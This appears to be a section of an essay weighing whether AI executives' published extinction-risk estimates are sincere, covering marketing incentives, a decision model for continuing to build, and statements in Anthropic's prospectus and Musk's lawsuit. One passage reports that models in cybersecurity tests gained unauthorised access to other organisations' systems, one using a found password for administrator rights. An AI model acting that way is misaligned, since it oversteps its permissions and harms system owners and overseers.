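Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can estimate the risk well. Leaving development unrestricted is also a decision, and it is hard to defend without assuming that the risk is fairly low. A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about its conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if the probabilities are so unreliable. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

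A rough number is good enough for some decisions. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, it doesn't matter whether the risk is 10% or 20%. But estimates often fall on both sides of such a threshold. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

A number can also show a speaker's priorities. Someone who gives 25% presumably wants more done about AI risk than someone who gives 0.01%, even if neither can defend the exact figure. But people differ in which numbers they consider high. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which is within the range that made Amodei sound alarming.

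An expert's judgement can be used without asking for a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that subjective assessments may be the best evidence available but argues that policymakers also have tools for handling uncertainty without probabilities.

Another commenter on the essay raised a problem that better evidence might not solve. To judge a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. For asteroids, it can start from the risk if nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such starting point, because the danger exists only if people build the technology, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

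Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to treat Amodei's 25% as evidence of how dangerous AI is, but he may still be making a sincere forecast that nobody, including him, has a reliable way to check.

### Marketing and softening

Others doubt the sincerity of the warnings. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. The accusation came up again in September, when Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% for human extinction shortly before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports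 that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the industry's worries "made up".

Alarm could also help a company by leading to rules that its competitors find harder to meet. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, Lichtenberg (2025) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who criticised "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Amodei had just called it an "outrageous lie" that he trusts only himself to build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Shendruk suspects that talk of extinction also benefits companies by distracting people from the harm AI is already doing.

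Huang also has interests at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money, and Anthropic has supported limits on chip exports. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount Huang's reassurance too.

The marketing explanation also fits the history poorly. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that people in the field have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. Shane Legg gave his 5–50% in 2011, long before his company sold a chatbot. Some of the fear is therefore older than the commercial reasons for expressing it, although those reasons may still affect how often a chief executive mentions it.

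In his resignation post, Jacob Coxon made the opposite accusation, that many executives sound milder in the press than in private. They would have reason to, because an extreme warning could frighten customers, investors and employees. Coxon worked at two of the labs and could have heard such conversations, but his account doesn't show how large the difference is. Sam Altman said he didn't want to go "too doomer", which shows that at least one chief executive was watching his tone.

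Marketing would raise the public figure and softening would lower it:

**Public figure = private estimate + exaggeration − softening**

Knowing that a leader has something to gain doesn't tell a reader whether to adjust the leader's figure up or down. A leader who says 25% could privately believe 15% and be exaggerating, or believe 40% and be playing down the danger. If both effects are equally strong, 25% matches the private estimate. The same person might also exaggerate to lawmakers and play down the danger to customers.

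An action that hurts a leader's own interests would be better evidence of what that leader believes. Amodei told an interviewer in 2025 that the debate needed "more people willing to go against their interest", and he has since called for slower development. But Anthropic's June proposal depended on its competitors agreeing to slow down too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus closely and concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down alone. Slowing down along with every other company would hurt Anthropic much less than doing so alone, so the proposal is weak evidence of how much risk Amodei sees.

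### What continued building reveals

A figure of 25% is convenient for someone who builds AI. It is high enough to justify a company devoted to safety but low enough that a good outcome remains the most likely one. A leader who said 90% would struggle to explain why the company exists, and warnings from one who said 0.1% would sound exaggerated. That convenience is a reason for suspicion, but a sincere estimate could easily fall in the same range. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave similar answers, though most of them had no company to defend.

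Critics sometimes argue that lab leaders can't believe their own numbers, because nobody would build something with a 25% chance of causing a disaster. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers raised a similar doubt about Musk during his lawsuit against OpenAI, remarking that "despite these risks" he was creating a company in the same field, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

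That reasoning would be sound if one company could remove the danger by stopping. Most lab leaders probably don't think they can. Let b be the chance of catastrophe if a lab keeps building, q the chance that its rivals build the technology without it, and a the chance of catastrophe if they do. Assuming there is no danger if nobody builds it, a leader who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should continue when:

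**b < q × a**

| Chance that rivals build anyway (q) | Risk if they do (a) | Risk if the lab stops (q × a) | Risk if the lab continues (b) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 57% | 55% | Continue |
| 95% | 2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | Continue |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 55% | Stop |

The first leader thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, the second puts the risk thirty times lower, and both continue. Their decisions depend on what they expect rivals to do and whether they think their own lab makes the world safer, so an observer can't infer either leader's probability from the decision to continue.

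Lab leaders do talk this way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes humanity's passage through this period as "inevitable". Musk testified that he had wanted OpenAI to be a "counterpoint" to Google, which at the time had all the money, computers and talent. TechRadar's *‘The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation’* reports that he also told the court he can make sure the robots are safe if his company builds them, which requires a good deal of confidence that they would be safer than anyone else's.

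The belief that rivals will build AI anyway is also convenient, and it can be self-fulfilling. If five companies each continue because they expect the other four to, all five will race even if each would rather stop. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, told the court that this winner-take-all race was itself a threat to humanity.

Companies also have commercial reasons to continue whether the risk is 1% or 50%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) describes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic stressed that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive.

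A leader who keeps building AI can't consistently care only about avoiding catastrophe and believe that their own lab makes it more likely. But most people who run companies also care about other things, including what AI could do for medicine and how much money it could make.

### Statements under legal duty

Lab leaders can usually speak loosely on a podcast without legal consequences. But a company that sells shares to the US public has to publish a prospectus describing the main risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

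Anthropic states that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. This warning is conditional, has no time horizon, and covers both existential and other catastrophes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company acknowledges such concern "within our organization". She also reports its warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

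None of these accounts quotes a probability from the prospectus. Nolan gives Amodei's 10–25% beside the company's warning, but that range comes from interviews. The lack of a number in the prospectus is weak evidence about what Amodei believes, because companies have to describe their risks but don't have to estimate their likelihood. Risk factors are also meant to warn investors about losing money, and The State of AI, a commentary site, observed before the filing that securities law has "no settled language" for a danger to the investors themselves.

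Anthropic is more specific about events that have already happened. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

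Repeating the existential warning in a legal document makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger for publicity. But lawyers often include remote risks, because omitting one could lead to a lawsuit and mentioning it does little harm. Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks it downplays the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. They may be using different standards, since the warning is extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive has given a 25% chance of things going really, really badly.

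Musk and Altman both testified under oath in spring 2026 in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. Roytburg (2026) reports that on his first day Musk told the jury AI "could kill us all". He also said he had "extreme concerns" about it, but press accounts of his testimony give no percentage. The judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, and she stopped Musk when he kept returning to the subject, saying of the jury, "They got it. It's enough," according to SFist (2026).

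Altman's reported testimony was mostly about money and control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he defended OpenAI's for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ AI Safety Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he described a "hair-raising" moment when his co-founders asked Musk who would control the company if he died. Neither article mentions Altman giving the odds of a catastrophe.

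The fact that Musk gave his warning under oath adds little to it. Like "non-zero", "could kill us all" is compatible with almost any probability. The warning also helped his case, because the more dangerous AI is, the worse it looks for OpenAI to have abandoned a mission to develop it safely. To learn more, a lawyer would have had to ask him for a percentage and which outcome and period it covered.
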